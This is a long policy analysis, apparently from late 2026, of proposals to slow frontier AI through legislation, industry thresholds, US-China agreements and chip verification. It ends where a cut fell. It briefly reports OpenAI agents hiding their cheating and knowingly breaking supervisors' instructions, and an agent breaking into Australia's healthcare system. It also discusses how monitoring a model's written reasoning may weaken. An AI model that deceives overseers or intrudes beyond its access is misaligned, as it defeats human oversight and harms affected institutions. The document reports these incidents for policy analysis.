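Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. His essay of 30 November concentrates on legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, because one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. A law that penalised racing by more than one unit would change the game's payoffs so that slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

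He sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Under the first, companies would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release. The third would place evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. These three would mainly improve information, which developers in the assurance game lack.

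The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits because the wait has more effect the faster development runs. If developers take six months to build each generation of models with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait could stretch the cycle to about nine months. If AI help later shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait could stretch it to four. These are upper limits, because researchers can continue with the older model while they wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would lengthen the six-month cycle by less than a tenth.

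The fifth principle concerns pacing in general. The law could limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could stop them from training and deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers thresholds and would let the regulator set them. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he names CAISSI, a federal AI safety body, as a suitable agency, and wants it to be able to block a model that is too capable for its safeguards even if it presents no imminent danger. Capability thresholds avoid the main defect of a fixed training cap, which gradually becomes less effective as methods improve. But Amodei doesn't specify the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether his law would stop any planned training run.

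He still thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. The first reason counts against a pause that China does not join, but much less against one that binds both countries, which is the kind his own third step would lead to if it succeeded. The other two are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that one is impossible.

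### Would the law slow anything?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that progress could still accelerate sharply under all five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his view and that of Sanders and Casar, who want their ban on superintelligence instead.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a scheme in which a company must halt if it cannot convince auditors that a particular model is safe. Westover, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, argues that this may halt development too late. He also thinks that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies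 would continue with official approval. The second objection seems stronger. An agency could address the first by setting its thresholds low, but it would still need a test for when a company may continue.

His colleagues had already suggested alternatives. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four, and recommend starting with the simplest:

- A temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on answering outside customers' requests.
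- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The company would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. Only 5 per cent would remain for everything else.
- A rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research. The authors suggest models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is Amodei's speed limit made three times as long or more.
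- A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. The authors' example is less than 1 per cent existential risk a month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

They consider the last of these the best in principle, but hard to carry out well. Their example of 1 per cent a month is also looser than it sounds, since it compounds to 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 per cent a year. The computing shares look easiest to check, because an auditor can measure chip use more reliably than the probability of a catastrophe. The four schemes would affect a company in very different ways, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve. Until that is settled, he writes, opponents will attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that would not come.

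The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. In the game, this means accepting the payoff for slowing alone for a while to raise the rival's estimate of p. How long the United States could do this depends on the size of its lead, which is disputed.

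Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. UA.News adds that after the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists publicly promised to revise it. Hot Air, a conservative blog that distrusts the company, also published a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what current frontier models take. If this is right, the law would apply to companies far behind the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that it would fall wholly or mainly on the leaders. The economist Alex Tabarrok,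 whom UA.News also cites, answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this argument is taking place in public.

Even if Amodei is sincere, these charges can make coordination harder, because a competitor that suspects the rules will favour Anthropic has a reason to oppose them, however much it fears accidents.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the antitrust problem

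OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may outstrip people, and to raise the limits as safeguards improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they call on other developers to make the same commitment. They argue that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

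That is a fair description of an assurance game, but the proposal includes nothing to assure companies that their rivals would comply. UA.News notes that it doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A threshold that depends on monitoring could stop a training run if somebody enforced it, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, goes too far when he dismisses OpenAI's limits as a fancy way of having none. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Business Today reports that Brockman thinks this may become less effective as more of the computation happens without being written down. If so, a strict monitoring test could halt training soon, and companies would be under pressure to apply a lenient one.

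OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the annual growth of frontier capability, with a new organisation backing the agreement. It also suggested that an international authority should inspect the largest projects. The developers made no such agreement in the next three years.

Antitrust law may be one reason rival companies find it hard to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits. Companies that agreed to postpone their next models would limit what they offer customers. Arguing that the delay improves safety would be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court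 rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous structures. A company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

The law still lets each company slow down on its own and say so, and lets companies share safety research or lobby together for legislation. Promising to stop if the others stop, as the assurance game requires, is legally riskier. No court appears to have ruled on such a promise when its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, and a judge might well weigh the benefits, but company lawyers will not want their company to be the test case. Amodei alludes to the problem in his first essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

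That support could come quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to shield medical suppliers from antitrust claims while they coordinated under its supervision. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more lasting AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Federally approved rules would carry much less antitrust risk for the companies than a private pact. Antitrust law is therefore a minor obstacle to a pause that Washington wants, though it remains a serious one if companies arrange a pause among themselves.

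### Washington and Beijing

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each has to rely on what it can observe and on the other's interest in keeping the agreement. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced an incident-reporting channel for AI and a continuing dialogue. The Americans called it a Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese statement called it the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

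An incident channel could help in a crisis, since a government that sees strange behaviour on its networks could ask whether the other side had lost control of something before assuming an attack. But the channel doesn't limit anyone's training, and the dialogue had not produced any limits on training by the time of the November outages. Nautilus wrote that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

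China's public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Hot Air quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, with some reason, because Amodei combines talks with export controls on chips. Yet China's own AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so Beijing can share Amodei's fear while rejecting his plan. Chinese researchers are also working towards recursive self-improvement. Two days before the September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map to AI that improves its own successors.

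The payoffs in this race depend on how much the follower relies on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the Americans, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Much of this following is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, but Chinese companies also copy methods that the Americans have shown to work. If the estimate is right, a slowdown in the United States would slow China somewhat as well, and the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than the game implies. The estimate is speculative, because nobody has observed Chinese AI development without American models to learn from.

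Even if both leaders wanted a deal, each would have to get it accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each seeks approval from the domestic groups that can block the result. Putnam calls the agreements that a country would approve its win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

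Suppose inspections are rated from 0, meaning none, to 10, meaning foreign officials in every data centre. If American politicians will accept nothing below 7 and the Chinese leadership nothing above 5, the two countries cannot reach a deal, even if both presidents privately prefer a pause to a race. If engineers then found a less intrusive way to confirm the same facts, the Americans might be satisfied with 4, and both sides would accept any level from 4 to 5. Better verification can therefore make an agreement easier to sell at home, as well as making cheating riskier.

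Putnam also noticed that a small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. A president who can truthfully say that his legislature will reject anything weaker may get better terms. If both sides do this, however, there may be no deal that both can accept. Putnam distinguishes between a government that breaks its word deliberately and one that makes a promise in good faith but can't get it approved at home. To Chinese officials, a refusal by the US Senate might look much like bad faith. China has no comparable public vote, but its security agencies, ministries and large companies can resist a deal, and outsiders find it harder to tell what they will accept.

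### How one side could check the other

The parties have to agree on what a pause forbids before anyone can check it. *AI breakout time*, an essay rushed out before the September summit, lists several possibilities. A pause could freeze each company at its current level, or let the weaker ones catch up with the leader and then stop. It could also forbid progress past a dangerous level of capability, or cap how many advanced chips one owner may hold. A freeze would suit the leader and annoy everyone else, while letting others catch up would remove the leader's advantage. The chip cap is the easiest to check because inspectors can count chips.

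There are practical ways to count AI chips. William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that the chips are costly capital goods that leave records when companies make them, sell them and write them off against tax. The scale of frontier training also helps. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, and he says that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI.

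At the middle of his range, the run used about 500,000 chip-months. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need 50 months to match it, assuming the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. Inspectors could therefore overlook a fair number of chips and still catch a frontier run.

Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, whereas a finished model can run on a much smaller group. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, measure the traffic on those connections, or rerun a sample of the recorded work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. Fithian says researchers have done much of the work on such tools, but that the tools will need time to become reliable. China and the United States might also each object that foreign inspectors would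 learn their commercial and military secrets.

Inference-only chips would reduce the need for all this. If factories made only chips that are impractical for training, the stock of training-capable chips would stop growing and then shrink as old ones failed. A government that later abandoned the agreement could not use its newer chips to catch up quickly. Manufacturers would find it hard to break such a rule unnoticed, because very few companies can supply the equipment they need. The printing machines come from a Dutch company, and Fithian mentions a single German company that makes their optics. China can build the second-best type of machine, but it still needs some components from abroad.

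Ten years is a long time for such a scheme to hold, and the main threat to it is better training methods. If these methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model like Astra would take about 18,500 chip-months after three years, and the cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could train it in under two months. If methods improved by only 1.5 times a year, the same job would still take about 15 months. Matching Astra would not put the cheat ahead of a frontier that had stopped at Astra's level, but the scheme's margin of safety would keep shrinking. A pause would also slow the discovery of better methods, though nobody knows by how much.

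Reinforcement learning is another weak point. Much of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference, so inference-only chips could do it. A developer would need training-capable chips only to adjust the model afterwards. Wesley Holliday, Fithian's co-author, says the new chips would prevent self-improvement through training new models. That seems right if a developer has only those chips, but it is less certain if the developer also has a hidden stock of older chips and uses them only for the adjustments.

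Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness, which could change quickly if AI disrupted society badly enough. Even then, a government could not switch to the new chips immediately, because manufacturers would need time to produce them. In the meantime, the pause would depend on the register of existing chips and on inspection tools that are still unfinished.

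## How support becomes a binding US limit

A federal law could restrict developers in the United States before the inspection tools are ready and before China agrees to anything. It would count as a coordinated pause even if Chinese companies continued training. Its supporters would need to pass a bill in both chambers of Congress, then secure either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

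### The votes at each step

A bill usually starts in committee. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, went to the Commerce Committee. Many bills go no further, since a committee's chair largely decides which ones it takes up. Democrats will hold the chairs from January 2027, which helps. But a pause bill that created a department, set prison terms and directed foreign policy would probably have to go through several committees, and any of them could hold it up. Unfinished bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

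A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if all 435 members vote. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* lists only two seats as undecided, both in Louisiana, where runoffs are due on 12 December. Republicans are the favourites in both. If they win them, the House will have 260 Democrats and 175 Republicans, and a pause bill could lose 42 Democrats and still pass without any Republican votes.

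A binding limit would be harder to pass in the Senate. Democrats and their independent allies will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). A simple majority can pass a bill, but opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. At least four Republicans would have to join them in that vote.

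The president can then sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law as long as Congress is in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes Yes | Republicans needed if about one Democrat in ten votes No |
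|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| House override | 290 | 30 | 56 |
| Senate override | 67 | 11 | 17 |

If Democrats are united, overriding a veto would require votes from a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of Republican representatives. If a tenth of Democrats defect, it would require well over a third of Republican senators. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but overriding a veto would still take 67 Senate votes.

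Congress rarely overrides a veto. In Trump's first term it overrode one of his ten, on the annual defence authorisation bill. Supporters of a pause might therefore try to attach it to a bill that most members think has to pass, so that the president would have to reject the whole bill to block the pause. But congressional leaders usually remove a clause that threatens to sink the rest of a bill.

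### The senator who decides

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why large majorities often fail to change the law. He orders legislators by their policy preferences and identifies the pivotal legislator, whose support decides whether a bill gets the required majority. In the Senate, this is the 60th most willing senator when ending a filibuster and the 67th when overriding a veto.

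Suppose policies are scored from 0 (no federal limit on training) to 10 (a permanent ban), and each senator votes for whichever is closer to their own ideal, the bill or the present law. If the present law is at 0, a senator whose ideal is x will support any bill up to 2x. If senators are ranked from strictest to most lenient, and the 60th's ideal is 2 and the 67th's is 1, a bill as strict as 4 can survive a filibuster, but only a bill of 2 or less can survive a veto.

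A campaign that moved the 30 most supportive senators from 7 to 10 would change neither figure, because they would already vote for a moderate bill. Moving the 67th senator from 1 to 1.5 would raise the strictest veto-proof bill from 2 to 3. Committed supporters still matter because they write the bills and keep the subject on the agenda, but they can't pass a bill stricter than the pivotal senator will accept. The president can also be pivotal, since the number of Republican senators needed would fall from 11 to 4 if Trump decided to sign.

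The Democrats' gains helped less than the totals suggest. In Maine, Troy Jackson defeated Susan Collins, a Republican who often broke with her party (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). If Collins would have been among the first Republicans to support a limit, the Democrats now need one fewer Republican but also have one fewer to persuade, so the pivotal senator's position is unchanged.

Krehbiel's model places every position on one scale, but AI legislation involves at least two. Many Republicans and much of the industry want federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. A Republican who dislikes limits might accept one in exchange for preemption, but the same exchange could drive away Democrats who want to keep state laws. Lawmakers have not agreed on preemption, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst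 harms* (2026). Each new state law also gives companies more reason to want a single national rule, and their allies in Congress could concede more to get one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The leading pause bill is far stricter than anything the pivotal senators have asked for. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal body was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

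That body would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

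Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist or do business. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use policies such as export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad). The US pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

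The length of the pause is hard to predict. The executive branch would have to set up the department and write the rules, so a president who opposed the law could shorten the pause by appointing a secretary who issued lenient rules within months. Sponsors could reduce this risk by putting minimum safety conditions in the law itself.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was speaking only for himself. Their endorsements show that some insiders would accept a ban, but they don't bring the bill votes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was needed. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump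 and Xi. If a group that wants enforceable limits won't endorse the bill, its sponsors are a long way from winning over the eleventh Republican senator.

### Could the ban cover existing models?

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed during September. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the later version.

| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
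|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | matches or exceeds it | exceeds it |
| Breadth | a broad range of domains or tasks | most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | included | not mentioned |
| Alternative test | could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | could destroy or disempower humanity |

Existing models may well qualify under the early wording, which uses "match" and doesn't specify whether the comparison is with a typical adult or a leading specialist. Frontier models already write software, translate, and answer examination questions at least as well as most adults, which is arguably a broad range of tasks.

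The later wording is narrower. A model that only equalled people would not qualify, and one that beat them at programming and mathematics would also have to beat them in most other domains. Whether a model qualifies still depends largely on which people it is compared with and how a court would count domains. A frontier model might already qualify if the standard is a typical adult working for an hour, but the case is weaker if it is a specialist working for a month, although a new model could change that quickly.

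The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may reach further than its main definition. Casar's examples in Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify a system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, so at least one existing system has shown the capacity to deceive. Read literally, the ban could remove today's leading models from the market. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, which could still be true if it removed only the most capable ones.

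This breadth loses votes, because a senator who might agree to delay the next generation of models has more to lose by banning products that constituents use at work. It also creates a legal problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, avoids most of these problems by defining an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that a developer can work out beforehand. The energy secretary could propose a new definition as methods changed. Hawley and Blumenthal want evaluations rather than a pause, but a pause bill could use the same threshold.

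### Sanders's speech and the plans for 2027

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and asked his colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to the Hindustan Times, he cited disruption to air travel, banking and email, and a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also cited an Australian disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system. The British and Australian reports are better evidence for his case than the disruption, which nobody has shown that AI caused. But his main argument doesn't depend on any single incident. He accepted that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would rather be safe than sorry.

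Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar want their bill to be a top priority for the new Congress, but the party's leaders have other priorities. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda of reversing cuts to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), restoring health-insurance tax credits and investigating the administration. AI may still come up early, through hearings or after another incident, but it will compete for time with the subjects most Democrats campaigned on.

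The AI proposals with the most support in Congress are also milder than a pause. The Associated Press lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some members want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards institute publish guidance on using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore it.

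Any of these could become a substitute policy, meaning a narrower measure that satisfies some supporters of a pause and so weakens demand for it. On the scale above, they might sit between 1 and 3, where the pivotal senators are. They could also make a later pause easier, since a regulator with evaluation reports would have stronger grounds for stopping a training run. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their bills with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. The president would be more likely to sign a bill confined to those subjects, but it would not restrict frontier training.

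In December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress is slow and needs the time to write good laws. Some Republicans have already joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI down, and Aroneanu expects the remaining resistance to collapse suddenly. He may be right about that, but Congress would have to approve the pause first, and it may be slow to do so.

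### The president and the White House Accord

Trump has been clear that he doesn't want to slow AI. At the United Nations in September, he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in" and said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He also rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology. He has ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. His remarks therefore show that he wants faster AI development, but not that he has considered and rejected a ban on systems beyond human control.

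After the midterms, the president reminded Democrats of his veto and said they would have to come to him, although he was open to good ideas. He told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to WGCU's *Democrats usher in new era* (2026). These remarks leave more room for a narrow safety bill, especially if companies wanted one and it included preemption, but they don't suggest that he would sign a pause.

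Trump has so far preferred to use the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies agree to let internal and external auditors assess safety, and the accord leaves open later regulation. It is voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as self-policing. An auditor who finds a problem can report it, but nobody can order a training run to stop.

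The accord therefore isn't a coordinated pause, but it gives Republican senators a reason to vote against compulsory rules, since they can say the companies have already agreed to audits. That argument would be much harder to defend if a signatory ignored its auditors and an accident followed.

### Limits without Congress

A president who changed his mind could act faster than Congress. Joe Biden's 2023 AI order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

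The government can require reporting much more easily than it can require a halt. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. More recently the Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. An order to stop frontier training would face both objections. Only the president can declare a national emergency, and doing so would give him additional powers over foreign transactions but no obvious power to ban a domestic training run. He might get further by pressing the companies to stop, since they depend on the federal government for contracts and permits.

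States don't need Congress to limit training. California could forbid large training runs within its borders, but companies would move them to other states, such as Texas. Banning the sale in California of models that broke a training cap might work better, because few developers would give up so large a market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that kept pigs in very small pens, even though nearly all of those farms were in other states. AI companies would argue that their case is different, and it isn't certain that the same reasoning would protect a training cap.

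California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has so far chosen oversight, signing an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent scrutiny of AI companies. States also face federal pressure. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them by passing a preemption law.

Judges could stop a single developer, for example by granting an injunction to people its systems had harmed or threatened. But they could hardly design a pause for the whole industry, because they rule on the parties before them. A series of large damages awards might slow several companies at once by making accidents cost them more.

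### Polls on regulation and polls on stopping

US public opinion favours more control over AI, but most pollsters ask about something weaker than a halt in training. The AP-NORC Center found in September 2026 that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Someone who holds that view may want slower development, stricter tests or better protection for workers without wanting any training run to stop.

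Sanders told the Senate that 81 per cent of Americans believe Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI and that 70 per cent oppose data centres in their communities. The Hindustan Times, which reported the figures, doesn't name the pollster or give the wording of the questions. Even if both figures are accurate, people who oppose a local data centre may want it built elsewhere rather than want fewer models trained.

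In a survey of 2,444 American adults soon after 2023's open letter, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 51 per cent would support a pause on AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). YouGov polls at about the same time found 58 to 61 per cent in favour, depending on the wording. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

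| Survey | Date | Sample | What people supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Americans; size not reported | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | A pause on AI research | 51% |

The two figures of 64 per cent are not comparable. The institute campaigns against superhuman AI, and its figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it was safe. The AP-NORC question mentions neither a ban nor a pause. The Rethink Priorities survey asked most directly about stopping, but it is more than three years old, and respondents didn't have to weigh a pause against Chinese competition or the loss of new products.

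A Republican senator also learns little from national totals about the people who choose the party's candidates. A separate AP-NORC survey found that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects had risen from 41 to 53 per cent in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. If concern about safety followed the same pattern, the national figures could rise substantially without persuading the eleventh Republican senator.

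### What the midterms showed

Politicians who want stricter rules read the November results as a mandate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning Democrats who campaigned on unease about data centres, including Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, elected senator in Ohio. Casar called the results an early tremor of a bigger AI earthquake. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

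In another exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which doesn't name the pollster. This doesn't show that AI decided votes, because a voter can call several things a major factor and still have voted the same way without any one of them. St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, lists the voters' main concerns as prices, the war with Iran and corruption, and leaves out AI. The Korea Times gives the same three.

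Campaign money doesn't settle the question either, because two networks of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates) have campaigned on opposite sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen support, wants light federal rules, while Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter ones.

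| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races then undecided |

Leading the Future won more often largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats, and it did badly in riskier races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports the most expensive failure, the defeat of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her defeat may not have been a rejection of AI money, even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and in Alaska, where CBS News credits the war and fuel prices. Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so many of those with industry support were bound to lose, and so did several Republicans whom Public First backed.

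A primary is a better test, because the candidates belong to the same party. The year's largest contest over AI was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, between Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, and Micah Lasher. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all primaries. Bores lost, even though Public First spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against him. But Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with Public First's help. Three contests are too few to show how voters in general treat supporters of regulation, and none of these candidates campaigned for a halt to training.

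The money may matter more for its effect on the Republicans who survived the election. Most of them hold seats that stayed Republican in a terrible year for the party, so a primary challenger threatens them more than a Democrat does. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money had more effect there, and only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI that spent more than $1 million against a Republican in Montana, has promised to oppose the industry's candidates.

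## What labour groups want and where they stand on limits

Unions are among the Democratic Party's closest allies. A pause bill could lose only 42 Democrats in the new House before it needed Republican votes, so determined opposition from unions could defeat it. Few unions have taken a public position on AI training, though people who follow AI politics often assume that they would oppose a training cap. Unions have argued mostly about how employers use AI and whether companies should be free to build more data centres.

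### What Congress heard about AI and jobs

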